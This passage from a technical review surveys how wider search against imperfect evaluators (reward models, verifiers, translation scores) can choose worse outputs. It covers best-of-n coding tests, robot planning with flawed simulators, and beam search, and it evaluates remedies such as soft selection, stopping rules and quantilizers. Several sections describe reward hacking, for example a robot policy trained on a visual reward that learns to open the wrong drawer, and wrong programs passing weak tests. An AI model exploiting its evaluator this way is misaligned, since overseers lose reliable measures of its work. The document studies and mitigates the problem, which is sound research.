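The best limit here is six attempts. If the penalty for a wrong program were eight points, the best limit would be three. With no penalty, more attempts would always help, because the share of tasks with a correct program keeps rising.

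Stroebl and colleagues applied the same scoring to real attempts, with the penalty for a wrong program ranging from zero to eight times the benefit of a correct one. The best number of attempts was often below ten, even though they ignored the cost of computation. For some weak models and high penalties it was zero, meaning the model was not worth using. This is evidence of overrating, since the short tests approve a growing share of wrong programs as the limit on attempts rises. Whether quality falls depends on how much worse the user considers a wrong program than no program. In software where a bug could become a security hole, the harm could be much larger than the benefit.

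Weaker models also produced more false positives. GPT-4o was more likely to be right on its first attempt than some weaker models were after passing the short tests, so those models could not match its accuracy however many attempts they made. Most of this effect came from a subset of tasks with particularly poor short tests. People wrote the short tests, and Stroebl and colleagues leave open whether tests written by a language model would give the same result.

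### How often a wider search does harm

A few failing reward models don't show how common failure is. Gui and colleagues tested a broader sample of 13 trained reward models on five tasks covering mathematics, science, general knowledge, programming and following instructions. The answers came from a public set to which four language models had each contributed, with 32 answers per question and about 500 questions per task. For each of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the researchers checked whether the four highest-scoring answers to a question were correct more often than its answers overall.

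This was true in 59 combinations. The six exceptions were all on MBPP+, the programming task, where the longer set of tests determined the final grade.

| Reward model | Ranking accuracy (50% is chance) | Best number of candidates | Points of accuracy lost by n = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus 7B | 54% | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 51% | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling 7B | 39% | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 46% | 1 | 4.5 |
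| InternLM2 7B | 45% | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron 340B | 48% | 1 | 7.6 |

Only Eurus showed a rise and then a fall that the researchers could distinguish from chance. In the last four rows, the search did harm from the second candidate onwards because the reward models ranked wrong programs above right ones more often than not. An ordinary test of ranking accuracy would have revealed this problem without a wide search. Across all 65 combinations, that test predicted trouble about as well as the measure based on top-scoring answers.

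Kwa and colleagues examined the scores of two reward models for heavy tails. The larger model, Starling 7B, gave ordinary generated text scores that were close to normally distributed, yet using it to choose programs made the choices much worse. Light tails therefore did not prevent bad choices when its scoring errors depended on whether the program was correct.

Whether a reward model helps also depends on which model generated the answers. The programs Eurus scored highest were correct 13 points more often than average when Llama 3 8B wrote them, but 13 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. The other five reward models in the table also helped with some generators and did harm with others. A search size that is safe with one generator may therefore not be safe with another.

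Searches of 32 candidates are small, so Gui and colleagues ran a second experiment with pools of 256. Qwen2.5 7B answered 500 difficult mathematics problems and 1,319 easier ones, and four reward models scored the answers. When the reward models received the question and answer in the usual format, none of the eight resulting curves, one for each reward model and problem set, had a decline distinguishable from chance.

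The researchers found one clear decline when they changed the input. They gave a reward model called Tulu 3 8B only the answer to each difficult problem, presented as if a user had written it. Accuracy peaked at four candidates and had dropped by 6 points at 256. The missing question can't explain the whole loss, because two other tests without the correct question produced no clear decline. In one, the researchers kept the usual chat format and replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted. Accuracy peaked at 96 candidates and fell by less than a point, which could have been chance. In the other, they paired each answer with the wrong question. The unfamiliar format in the first test may have caused much of the 6-point loss.

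### Searches of thousands of candidates

The decline that Cobbe and colleagues found began only after 400 candidates, more than Gui and colleagues tested in either experiment. Yano and colleagues searched much further, using a public collection with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. The problems covered mathematics, formal proofs and programming contests. They scored the answers with six leading reward models and simulated 1,000 searches for each n.

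In about 71% of cases, correct answers had the higher average score but wrong answers had the wider spread. If scores are normally distributed, this combination makes a search harmful once it is wide enough. Wrong answers had the higher average in only 11% of cases.

The accuracy figures are much less alarming. The table shows results for four of the reward models, first for all cases and then for the cases that Yano and colleagues classed as reward hacking.

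| Reward model | All cases, n = 32 | All cases, n = 8,192 | Hacking cases, n = 32 | Hacking cases, n = 8,192 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen3 1.7B | 32.6% | 37.3% | 15.8% | 3.7% |
| Skywork Qwen3 4B | 33.1% | 37.5% | 25.2% | 17.9% |
| Skywork Qwen3 8B | 33.5% | 39.5% | 15.7% | 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B RB2 | 31.5% | 34.3% | 19.0% | 5.7% |

Over all cases, accuracy was still rising at 8,192 candidates with each of these reward models, though it gained only 3 to 6 points from 256 times as many answers. A wide search can do serious harm on individual problems, but the figures for the hacking cases exaggerate this. The researchers picked those cases because hacking occurred in them, which partly explains why the average falls. Also, more than half of the searches with 8,192 candidates include the highest-scoring of the 10,000 answers, so an accuracy near zero on one problem may just mean that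 this answer was wrong.

In many cases, wrong answers have more widely spread scores than right ones, yet overall accuracy keeps rising as the number of candidates grows. One likely reason is that the difference in spread is often too small to make up for the wrong answers' lower average score. On easy mathematics problems answered by Llama 3 8B, the formula of Yano and colleagues, applied to the average figures for a reward model called RAMO, predicts that wrong answers catch up with right ones at about 20 candidates. On harder problems answered by Pythia 12B, scores from Skywork Qwen3 8B have a variance of 20 for wrong answers and 19 for right ones, and right answers have a much higher average. Wrong answers would catch up there only in a search far larger than anyone could run.

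The other reason is that variance measures spread in both directions, while only high-scoring answers can be chosen. On the same easy problems, all six reward models gave wrong answers scores that spread further below the middle than above it. Much of the extra spread therefore came from answers that the reward models correctly gave very low scores. The formula assumes a symmetrical distribution, so it will tend to predict harm too early in cases like this.

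All the generators in these experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and much stronger ones now exist. The evidence is mixed on whether those would do better. Stroebl and colleagues found that stronger models produced fewer false positives, but Gao and colleagues found that using a larger generator barely changed the overstatement.

### What high-scoring wrong answers look like

A falling curve does not show that the winning answers are unusual, because they might be ordinary wrong answers that happened to get high scores. Someone has to inspect the answers to find out which they are.

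For the six reward models that failed on the programming task, Gui and colleagues compared wrong programs ranked in the top eighth with other wrong programs. The high-ranking ones looked more polished. They were about 13% longer and slightly more likely to be valid code, to define the function the task asked for, and to include a description of what the function does. They were 13 percentage points more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, but 13 percentage points less likely to contain examples or checks of the program's own output.

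Most of these differences are small. Programs with explanations are not unusual, so this is weak evidence that winners become atypical. A search of 32 candidates may be too small to find anything rarer. The six reward models also scored the same pool of programs, so their agreement is not six independent findings.

By contrast, the false positives that Stroebl and colleagues examined were less well presented than correct programs. For every model, they more often broke the naming rules given in the request and did worse on comments, line length and function length. This makes sense because unit tests run the program and don't measure presentation, so careless code can pass if it gives the right outputs on the few inputs they cover. A reward model scores a program without running it, so good presentation can earn a high score.

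High-scoring wrong answers also don't share a simple feature such as length. Gao and colleagues mention other experiments in which optimizing against a reward model led to very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones. In the mathematics condition where Tulu 3 8B failed, the top 1% of answers were shorter than the rest, so a filter for long answers would have missed the failure. These answers also contained fewer equations and were less likely to state a final answer in the expected form. With the usual format, the same reward model's top answers were more likely than others to state the result properly.

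## Controlled experiments: robot planning and sequence search

An evaluator usually scores a language model's answer once, when it is complete. A robot chooses a movement, carries it out and chooses again, so a single task can involve dozens of selections. Programs that build a translation or a proof piece by piece also select repeatedly, and they must score unfinished candidates. Both kinds of search have produced clear cases of harm, though the harm depends heavily on the evaluator and the task.

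### A robot arm with a faulty simulator

The experiment by Khattar and colleagues resembles the delivery depot more closely than the text experiments do, because its tasks have explicit safety rules. The model π0.5, which turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements, controls a simulated robot. The 60 cases are 20 instructions, each at three levels of difficulty, and their rules cover how to grasp objects and avoid obstacles and human hands.

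At each decision, the model proposes n short movements, with n between 1 and 75. The verifier simulates five control steps of each movement and scores it, half on predicted rule violations and half on progress, such as grasping the right object or moving it towards its destination. The arm carries out the highest-scoring movement, and the process repeats. An attempt lasts up to 200 control steps, so it can involve up to 40 selections.

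The researchers put three kinds of error into the verifier. One shifted the predicted positions of objects at random, with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. Another made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly. The arm that carried out the movements always followed the correct physics, so the errors could affect only which plan was chosen.

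| Verifier | n | Attempts completed safely | Attempts with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any (no choice to make) | 1 | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Position noise | 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
| The three flawed verifiers pooled | 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |
| Accurate | 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |

On average, a wide search with a flawed verifier was no worse than no search. It improved safe completion by about half as much as a search with an accurate verifier would have. It reduced violations by only about a fifth as much, and chance could easily explain a reduction that small. The flawed verifier also scored the chosen movements too highly. Under position noise, the movements chosen from 75 candidates averaged 0.190, but the same movements averaged 0.020 in the accurate simulator.

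Some tasks went much worse than the average. With the arm simulated as too strong, safe completion on the hardest human-interaction tasks fell from 82% to 70% as the number of candidates rose from 30 to 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. In a banana-placing task with the arm simulated as too weak, every attempt succeeded, but the share that broke a rule rose from 40% with 5 candidates to 80% with 50. With position noise, safe completion of a soda handover fell from 50% with 5 candidates to 10% with 75, without any violations.

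Khattar and colleagues picked these examples after seeing the results, and each figure for a single task comes from only ten attempts. With so many combinations of task, error and n, some large falls would occur by chance. The decline on the human-interaction tasks persisted when the researchers increased the attempts per case from 10 to 18, but a similar decline on obstacle-avoidance tasks weakened.

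### Unsafe movements that the verifier misses

An unsafe choice can be accepted even when the verifier is accurate, because progress can outweigh a predicted violation. An unsafe choice is missed only when the verifier fails to predict the violation.

To isolate the unsafe movements that the predictions missed, Khattar and colleagues tested a stricter rule that discards every candidate with a predicted violation and then picks the remaining one with the most progress. Any unsafe movement that passes this filter is one the predictions missed. They applied the rule to saved decisions from the 40 easier cases under position noise, using the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or all 75 of the same candidates. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe movement rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75.

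A wide search weakens the filter because it gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake. Suppose that every available movement is unsafe, and that each has an independent 10% chance of looking safe. With five candidates, the filter rejects all of them 59% of the time. With 75, it almost never does, and the planner chooses one of the movements that wrongly passed. In the experiment, the filter rejected every candidate at 268 decisions with 5 candidates, 3 decisions with 30, and none with 50. The researchers left these decisions out of their counts, so some of the 66 additional missed choices may come from situations in which the filter rejected every candidate in the narrower search. They did not test whether the arm could have stopped safely in those situations.

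With the ordinary weighted score, missed unsafe choices also rose under the other two errors, from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42. Adding the filter would not have changed any of these choices. The verifier predicts no violation for such a movement, so it passes the filter. All movements that pass have a perfect safety score, so the one with the highest total score also has the most progress. The filtered search therefore selects the same movement again, and only information from outside the verifier can rule it out.

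A wider search can increase the number of violations that the verifier cannot detect while slightly reducing the total, because it also offers more alternatives to the movements that the verifier correctly predicts to be unsafe. Undetected violations therefore make up a larger share of those that remain.

### Softer selection and different weights

Khattar and colleagues tried two remedies with 75 candidates. The first picks a candidate at random but favours those with higher scores, so that one overrated movement is less likely to decide the outcome. They tested four settings for how steeply the probability of being picked rises with the score. With the best setting for each type of error, safe completion rose from 48.7% to 53.0% when the simulated arm was too weak and from 47.8% to 52.2% when it was too strong. Violations fell by two to three percentage points in both cases. Under position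 noise, safe completion rose by only about one point.

The first two results are better than the 49.8% that the accurate verifier achieved by always choosing the top scorer, possibly because even the accurate verifier looks only five steps ahead. But each of those two results is also the best of several noisy results, so the optimizer's curse applies and the real improvement is probably smaller.

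The second remedy changes how much safety and progress count in the total score. The researchers fitted new weights for each kind of error, using saved candidates that they had also scored with the accurate simulator. On the hardest human-interaction tasks, with the arm simulated as too strong, the new weights reversed the decline, and safe completion rose from 80% with 30 candidates to 86% with 75.

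The benefit did not extend to the other tasks. Across the 57 held-out cases, safe completion was 52.3% with soft selection under the original weights and only 53.9% with new weights for the same error. When the simulated arm was too weak, safe completion fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1%. Under position noise, the fitting procedure gave safety a weight of zero, presumably because predicted violations had become nearly uninformative. Safe completion and violations then both rose.

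### Planning with a reward learned from people

Khattar and colleagues designed their verifier's errors, whereas *Goodhart in the Planner* (Bakshi and Bose, 2026) studies errors that arise when a reward model learns from people's comparisons of short robot recordings. The planner starts from a cloned policy, a model trained to imitate recorded behaviour. At each step it draws 256 variations on that policy's plan, scores them, and carries out the first movement of a weighted average of them. Most of the experiments keep the number of plans fixed and change the weights. Gentle search spreads the weight over many plans, while hard search puts nearly all of it on the top scorer, much as best-of-n does.

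The planner used the correct physics to predict each plan's result, so any harm came from the learned reward. The table gives the true return, which is the total reward as defined by the task's designers.

| Task and training labels | Cloned policy, no search | Gentle search | Hard search | Hard search with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
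| Open a drawer, 500 synthetic labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Slide a plate, 500 synthetic labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |
| Two-legged runner, 2,000 crowd labels | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| One-legged hopper, 2,000 crowd labels | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |

With the human labels, hard search failed in all 20 runs to open the drawer, although the cloned policy opened it every time. The last column shows that search itself usually helped, except on the hopper, which often fell over under hard search even with the true reward. On another task, opening a window, hard search improved results at every number of labels tested.

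The human labels were also the most accurate. They agreed with the true ranking on 97.6% of the pairs where the person expressed a preference, and the reward model trained on them correctly predicted 97% of unseen preferences. However, the person could not choose in 55 of the 300 pairs. Hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs when Bakshi and Bose put all 300 pairs in their true order, but never when they used only the 245 pairs the person had decided, also in their true order. A planner compares 256 similar plans, so it depends on the kind of close comparison that the person had left undecided.

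An ordinary accuracy test can therefore miss the problem. The reward model trained on 500 synthetic drawer labels ranked 88% of unseen pairs correctly, but its scores for the planner's own plans had a correlation of only 0.07 with the true returns. A useful test has to include the candidates the planner will compare.

Bakshi and Bose also work out how accurate those scores must be. If the errors have standard deviation σ across N plans, choosing the top scorer can fall short of the gain the scores predict by as much as

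σ√(N − 1).

As in the worst case for best-of-n described earlier, almost all the error falls on the winner. With 256 plans, the winner's true value is about 16σ below its score, but the best of 256 normally distributed scores is only about 2.8 standard deviations above the average. A gain is therefore certain only if σ is less than 0.18 of the scores' standard deviation, which means a correlation of about 0.98 between score and true value. A planner that is given the size of the errors and spreads its weight across plans accordingly can guarantee some gain from any positive correlation.

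The recorded runs provide some evidence that the chosen plans become unusual. With the synthetic labels, hard search moved the robot's hand into a part of the workspace absent from the training data, and the reward model's estimate of the whole run rose as the true return fell. With the human labels, the robot pulled about 10 centimetres in front of the handle, and the estimate fell along with the true return. Bakshi and Bose interpret this second pattern as a repeated optimizer's curse, in which each plan looks good when the planner chooses it but turns out worse than expected when the planner plans again. They don't regard their interpretation of either pattern as proven. In the window task, most of the robot's positions were outside the training data even without search, and searching still helped, so unfamiliar plans were not necessarily bad.

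A separate test varied the number of candidates by choosing among noisy copies of the cloned policy's action. On the drawer task, a single noisy action earned 755, but the best-scoring of 16 earned only 530 when the verifier was trained on 500 synthetic pairs. On the plate task, selection was already harmful with four candidates. Selection with a verifier trained on 2,000 pairs did better than a single noisy action at every number of candidates tested.

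The safest remedy tested was to check the reward model on 100 pairs of the planner's own plans and search only as hard as the result justified. With this check, the robot opened the drawer every time, but with the human-trained reward model it did so by not searching at all. Labelling the planner's own behaviour preserved more of the benefit of search. When half of the 500 labels were used for this, hard search scored 834 on the drawer task instead of 504.

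### A policy that learns to open the wrong drawer

In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy against a visual reward model, so their main experiment doesn't vary n. It shows that one kind of failure can become more common while the success rate rises. The robot was told to open the middle drawer. After training against a reward model called Robometer, success rose by 10.2 percentage points, but cases in which it opened a different drawer rose by 10.9. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised success by 13.9 points and wrong-drawer failures by only 1.6, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

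Robometer gave successes an average score of 0.64 and wrong-drawer failures 0.61, while the average over all attempts was 0.32. In most failures, the robot achieved very little and the score was low, so the reward model looked accurate. It scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time, but above a randomly chosen wrong-drawer failure only 54%.

Luo and colleagues explain the change with a simple rule. Under weak optimization, a kind of outcome becomes more common if it scores higher on average than the outcomes it can replace. Wrong-drawer failures met this condition even though successes scored slightly higher. The researchers used the rule to predict, before training, which of three arrangements of cubes would lead the robot to stack the wrong one. Wrong-cube stacks rose from 20% to 69% in the predicted arrangement and disappeared in the other two. Wrong-drawer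 failures also rose on a physical robot, from 8.3% to 24.2% of trials.

The outcome of strong optimization depends on the highest scores rather than the averages, as the theory of competing populations predicts. In one version of the experiment, the policy stayed fixed and training changed only a selector, which chose among 24 noise inputs that each led to different movements. With one training method, the selector concentrated on the highest-scoring inputs. Wrong-drawer failures then became dominant, and the success rate fell.

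The researchers repaired the reward by moving every object the instruction didn't mention back to its original position in the simulator, then scoring new images of the result. A robot therefore got no credit for opening the wrong drawer. Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points without a clear rise in wrong-drawer failures.

### Building a candidate one piece at a time

A guided search scores unfinished candidates and uses the scores to select which ones to continue, whereas best-of-n compares independent candidates once they are complete. The most common version is beam search, which extends each partial sequence in several ways, scores the extensions, and keeps a fixed number of the best, called the beam width. It repeats this until the sequences are complete.

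Choosing the best of n candidates once makes any given output at most n times as likely. Repeating the selection at each step can favour rare candidates much more strongly. If a program builds a ten-step sequence by drawing four options for each step and keeping the best, each step can become up to four times as likely. A particular sequence can then become up to 4¹⁰, or about a million, times as likely, although the program has drawn only 40 options.

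A guided search also never returns to a branch it has discarded. Beam search may therefore drop a good plan because its first step looks unpromising, whereas best-of-n would score the whole plan. The surviving candidates often share most of their content. *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search* (2026) observes that the options at a given step are often near-duplicates, so the number of candidates can overstate how much the search has explored.

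### When the highest-scoring translation is empty

Machine translation provided an early example of harm from wider search. A translation's score is the probability that the translation model assigns to it, so the same model both generates and evaluates translations. Researchers usually measure quality with BLEU, which compares the words and phrases in the output with those in a human translation.

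In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles varied the beam width for eight language pairs. Translation quality rose at first, but in almost all cases it fell beyond some width, which ranged from 4 (Czech to English) to about 30 (English to Romanian). It fell mainly because wider beams produced shorter translations. Dividing each translation's score by its length reduced the problem, but quality still fell with very wide beams. In a Russian-to-English system described in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation* (2018), widening the beam from 10 to 1,000 lowered BLEU by more than 20 points and left 37.3% of the translations empty.

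Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, removed the limit on search width by finding the highest-scoring translation of each sentence exactly. Adding a word to a partial translation can only lower its probability, so their program could safely abandon any partial translation that already scored below the best complete one found so far.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the highest-scoring translation | Empty translations |
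|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely next word only | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

The model gave its highest score to an empty German translation for more than half of the 2,169 English sentences. Ordinary beam search produced good translations only because it failed to find the empty ones.

A translation model's most probable output can be very atypical. A long translation has a low probability even when every word is sensible, because the model divides its probability among many good ways to phrase the sentence. If it assigns a probability of 80% to each word of a 30-word translation, the whole translation has a probability of 0.8³⁰, or about 1 in 800. If the probability of stopping immediately is 1 in 500, the empty translation scores higher. An exact search would always choose the empty translation over the 30-word one, although random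 sampling would produce an empty translation only about once in 500 tries.

Stahlberg and Byrne ruled out empty translations by requiring at least a quarter of the source sentence's length, but exact search still tended to return translations that were much too short. When they required the length of the human translation, exact search scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, against 37.0 for a beam of 10. The model's scores were thus useful for comparing translations of the right length but unreliable for comparing translations of different lengths.

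The winning sequences were unusual in ways other than length. Cohen and Beck (2019), in *Empirical Analysis of Beam Search Performance Degradation in Neural Sequence Models*, examined three tasks, including translation and image captioning. Wider beams more often chose sequences that began with very improbable words and continued with probable ones. A narrow beam would have dropped such a beginning at once. These sequences tended to be worse, and when the researchers prevented the search from departing far from the most likely words early on, quality no longer fell as the beam widened. *Language-Informed Beam Search Decoding for Multilingual Machine Translation* (2024) found that wider beams also produced more output in the wrong language. In French-to-German tests, the outputs that were in French nearly copied the original sentence.

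These results are strong evidence that a wide search can select a rare kind of output and lower quality, but they come mostly from older systems. *Salute the Classic* (2024) tested a large language model fine-tuned for translation from German to English. Wider beams made its wording more like the human translation and hardly changed how well it conveyed the meaning.

### Step-by-step scores in reasoning

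Language models can solve problems using beam search over whole reasoning steps instead of words. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. A beam of width k generated k² candidates at each step and kept the best k. Each search scored candidates using either the model's confidence in its own text or a process reward model, which estimates whether each step is correct.

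| Model | Own confidence: width 1 → 4 | Process reward model: width 1 → 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.3% → 71.4% | 71.7% → 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.7% → 54.3% | 59.2% → 65.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 42.4% → 38.5% | 42.3% → 51.2% |

Searching by confidence clearly did not help. It less clearly did harm, since the two declines are at most 1.5 times their standard errors. When Mistral answered a biology question correctly without a search but wrongly with one, the wrong solution consistently scored higher. In 44% of the selections on those questions, the top two candidates had almost equal scores.

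Dalal and colleagues explain the results with a formula for the largest useful number of candidates,

n = 1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

where Δ is the difference in true quality between correct and incorrect candidates and σ is the standard deviation of the scoring errors. At this point, the best-scoring of the wrong candidates typically scores as high as the correct one. The formula assumes that there is only one correct candidate however many the program generates. Picking at random would then succeed only once in n tries, and choosing by score still does better than that. With a fixed generator, more candidates also include more correct ones, and normal errors of equal spread never make a wider search harmful. If the declines for Llama and Mistral are real, they probably come from errors that depend on the candidate, such as high confidence in fluent but mistaken steps.

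Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared guided search with independent sampling. They measured how often at least one of the finished solutions was correct, which is an upper limit on the accuracy of any final choice among them. With one solution, guided search was far better, and on school mathematics problems it led by more than 20 percentage points when guided by a process reward model. With 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and with 32 it trailed by about 5 points. On harder competition problems, it trailed by nearly 30 points.

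Guided search still improved as it returned more solutions, but more slowly than sampling. In a separate test, generating more options at each step while keeping eight brought no improvement and sometimes lowered the success rate. Yu and colleagues also traced the failures of searches guided by a verifier that predicts the final outcome. In between 77% and 89% of these failures, there was a step where the search generated at least one promising option but discarded every promising option it had. These failures were more common when promising options were rare, which is when a search would be most useful.

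Beam search can lose the best solution even when its scores have no random errors, if they measure the average quality of a branch's continuations instead of the quality of the best one. A branch with one excellent solution among many poor ones can then rank below a branch where every solution is mediocre. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives an example where beam search discards every branch with the right first step unless the beam's width grows exponentially with the length of the solution. For a solution of 40 steps, a beam half a million branches wide would still fail. *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives another example, where a beam of width one loses the best solution at least three quarters of the time, however many options it generates at each step.

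## Experiments that change how the winner is chosen

Most of the experiments so far kept the top-scoring candidate and varied the number of candidates. Researchers have also changed the selection rule. If errors among the highest scores make wide searches choose worse plans, a rule that relies less on those scores should improve the results. The same rule should give worse results when the evaluator is sound, because the highest-scoring candidates are then usually the best.

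Any rule that selects more weakly will tend to meet both predictions, as a smaller search would. It is more useful to compare the rule with best-of-n using the n that performs best. A rule that only matches that performance does no better than a smaller search could. To clearly beat it, a rule must tell overrated candidates from good ones or add information that the scores lack.

### Drawing among the high scorers

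Soft best-of-n generates and scores n candidates as usual, then picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(γ × score). γ sets how strongly the choice favours high scores. If three candidates score 3, 4 and 8, their chances are 27%, 29% and 44% when γ is 0.1, and 7%, 11% and 82% when γ is 0.5. When γ is zero, all candidates are equally likely, and as γ grows, the method approaches best-of-n.

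With γ fixed, adding candidates strengthens the selection only up to a limit. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves this for scores between 0 and 1 and shows how quickly the selection approaches that limit. If no answer is more than ten times as likely at the limit as it is under the generator, 81 candidates bring the average score within 10% of its limit.

Aminian and colleagues found that softer selection helps most when the reward model is poor. This may be because large errors matter more under harder selection. Their measure of the reward model's error averages the squared errors over the generator's answers, giving large errors more weight as γ rises. It equals the ordinary mean squared error at γ = 0 and the largest squared error on any answer in the limit of best-of-n.

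Khalaf and colleagues developed HedgeTune to choose γ from data. It needs a sample of answers with both scores and true values, which developers might obtain once from a judge too expensive for everyday use.

1. Replace each score with its percentile among the generator's answers.
2. For a trial value of γ, work out how often the soft rule would pick each answer.
3. Among the picked answers, check whether those with higher percentiles have higher true values. If they do, raise γ, and if they have lower true values, reduce it.
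4. Stop when percentile and true value are uncorrelated among the picks, because stronger selection then brings no further gain.

A similar calculation can set n for ordinary best-of-n. The method assumes that average true value has a single peak as selection strengthens. Khalaf and colleagues state this as a theorem, but it can't hold for every evaluator. If the scores are misleading only in a band just below the top, average true value can rise, fall and rise again.

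In the tests with trained reward models, soft selection at the best γ reached the peak of the best-of-n curve and did not decline as n grew. When a reward model was misleading from the start, the best γ was zero. The 10% gain in the test with a planted fault was relative to best-of-n at the same n, not at its best n.

Soft selection by percentile only matches the peak because, with strength γ, it is almost the same as best-of-m with m = γ + 1. As before, let u be the share of answers that score below a given one. From a very large pool, the soft rule picks answers in proportion to e^(γu), whereas best-of-m picks them in proportion to u^(m−1). Near the top, ln u is almost equal to u − 1, so u^(m−1) is nearly proportional to e^((m−1)u), which is the soft rule with γ = m − 1. If the depot generated 10,000 routes and chose softly by percentile with γ = 84, it would save about 6.7 minutes on average,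 as it does when it generates 85 routes and takes the best.

Soft selection by raw score can do much worse. A route over Quarry Lane scores 30 minutes, so its weight is e^(30γ), and a few such routes can outweigh thousands of ordinary ones. With 10,000 routes, the average saving is at most about 1.7 minutes for any value of γ.

### Caps and stopping rules

Gui and colleagues tested caps on n with their 65 combinations of task and reward model. They split each task's questions in half. On one half, they checked whether the four highest-scoring of 32 answers were correct less often than answers in general. If so, they found the n that worked best on that half and used it as a cap on the other half. Otherwise they left n at 32. They then swapped the halves.

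| Average gain in accuracy over best-of-32 | Cap on n | Soft selection by percentile |
|---|---|---|
| The 6 combinations with bad top-scoring answers | 9.2 points | 9.2 points |
| All 65 combinations | 0.85 points | 0.68 points |

Six gains of 9.2 points, averaged over 65 combinations, come to 0.85 points, so the cap made almost no difference to the other 59. The same arithmetic implies that soft selection lowered results for those 59 by an average of about 0.2 points. Weakening a sound evaluator should cause a small loss like this, but the difference between the two rules is too small to distinguish from chance.

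These gains are weak evidence about extreme scores in particular. With three of the six reward models (Starling 7B, InternLM2 7B and Nemotron 340B), considering two or more candidates clearly made the results worse, so the best cap was one candidate, which left the reward model nothing to choose between.

Yano and colleagues designed a stopping rule that needs no information about which answers are correct. As candidates arrive, the program fits two overlapping normal distributions to their scores and treats the one with the higher average as the scores of the correct answers. If the other distribution is wider, the program estimates the crossover n* from the formula given earlier. It stops after drawing that many candidates, with a minimum of 32, and returns the best-scoring one.

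The experiments focused on RAMO, the reward model for which hacking was most common. On problems where a wide search did harm, the rule improved accuracy and saved a good deal of computation. It did not improve accuracy on the others. At 64 candidates, the new rule and several versions of an earlier stopping rule all reached about 32% accuracy. At 1,024, the new rule reached 33.9%, while the best version of the earlier one reached 32.2%.

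This is a more specific test than a uniform cap, because the rule weakens selection only where the theory of two competing populations predicts trouble. The rule still returns the highest-scoring candidate drawn, so on any one problem it can do little better than best-of-n with a well-chosen n.

### Pessimism and the shape of the scores

Soft best-of-n gives candidates weights that rise exponentially with their scores, while the pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues uses weights that rise linearly above a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.2, candidates that score 0.3, 0.4 and 0.8 have chances of 11%, 22% and 67% of being chosen under the pessimistic rule. With exponential weights and γ = 10, the last candidate's chance would be 98%.

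In the experiments, this rule kept its accuracy as n grew. But Yu, Wu and Block (2026) report in *From Curiosity to Caution* that it struggled to beat best-of-n with the best n for most generators and reward models. Sriraman and Block agree that well-tuned best-of-n mostly gave better answers or needed fewer samples. Both criticisms come partly from Block, who helped develop the pessimistic rule. The linear weights seem to protect mainly by weakening the selection.

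Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, adjust the weights separately for each request. They rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and model the share of answers within a distance d of the maximum as d^(1/κ), where κ is estimated from the scores. If κ is 0.5, only 1% of answers score within 0.1 of the maximum, and if κ is 2, 32% do. The weights are nearly exponential when high scores are rare and nearly linear when they are common. Hsu and colleagues call the second case heavy-tailed, a term that has a different meaning elsewhere in this subject.

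They weigh the benefits of selection against its risks. When high scores are rare, a cautious rule with linear weights hardly ever reaches them and wastes most of the search. Even a cautious rule finds high scores when they are common, so stronger selection mainly adds exposure to the reward model's errors. On mathematics, multiple-choice and human-preference tests, the adaptive rule outperformed fixed-weight rules across a range of generators and reward models.

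However, you can't tell from the scores alone whether the highest-scoring answers are good. Gui and colleagues tested how well different measures predicted which combinations would benefit from a cap. A measure based on the correctness of top-scoring answers ranked a combination that would benefit above one that wouldn't 98% of the time, and ordinary ranking accuracy did so 97% of the time. The spread of the top scores did so only 36% of the time, which is worse than guessing. They did not test Best-of-Tails because their data lacked information it needs. The success of Best-of-Tails is evidence that the best strength of selection varies between requests, but not that the method detects errors.

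### Quantilizers

In *Quantilizers* (2016), Jessica Taylor proposed a rule that limits harms the evaluator fails to score. A quantilizer starts from a trusted distribution of actions, such as the actions people usually take in the same situation. It ranks the actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to how common they are in the trusted distribution. With q = 1%, each action in the top hundredth is 100 times as likely to be picked as it would be under the trusted distribution, and no other action can be picked.

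To derive the guarantee, let p(a) be the probability of action a under the trusted distribution and h(a) the harm it does, which is zero or more. The quantilizer picks a with a probability of at most p(a)/q. Its expected harm is the sum over all actions of that probability times h(a), so

expected harm ≤ Σ h(a) × p(a)/q = (1/q) × (expected harm under the trusted distribution).

Because the argument doesn't use the scores, the limit holds no matter how wrong the evaluator is, and for kinds of harm nobody has thought of.

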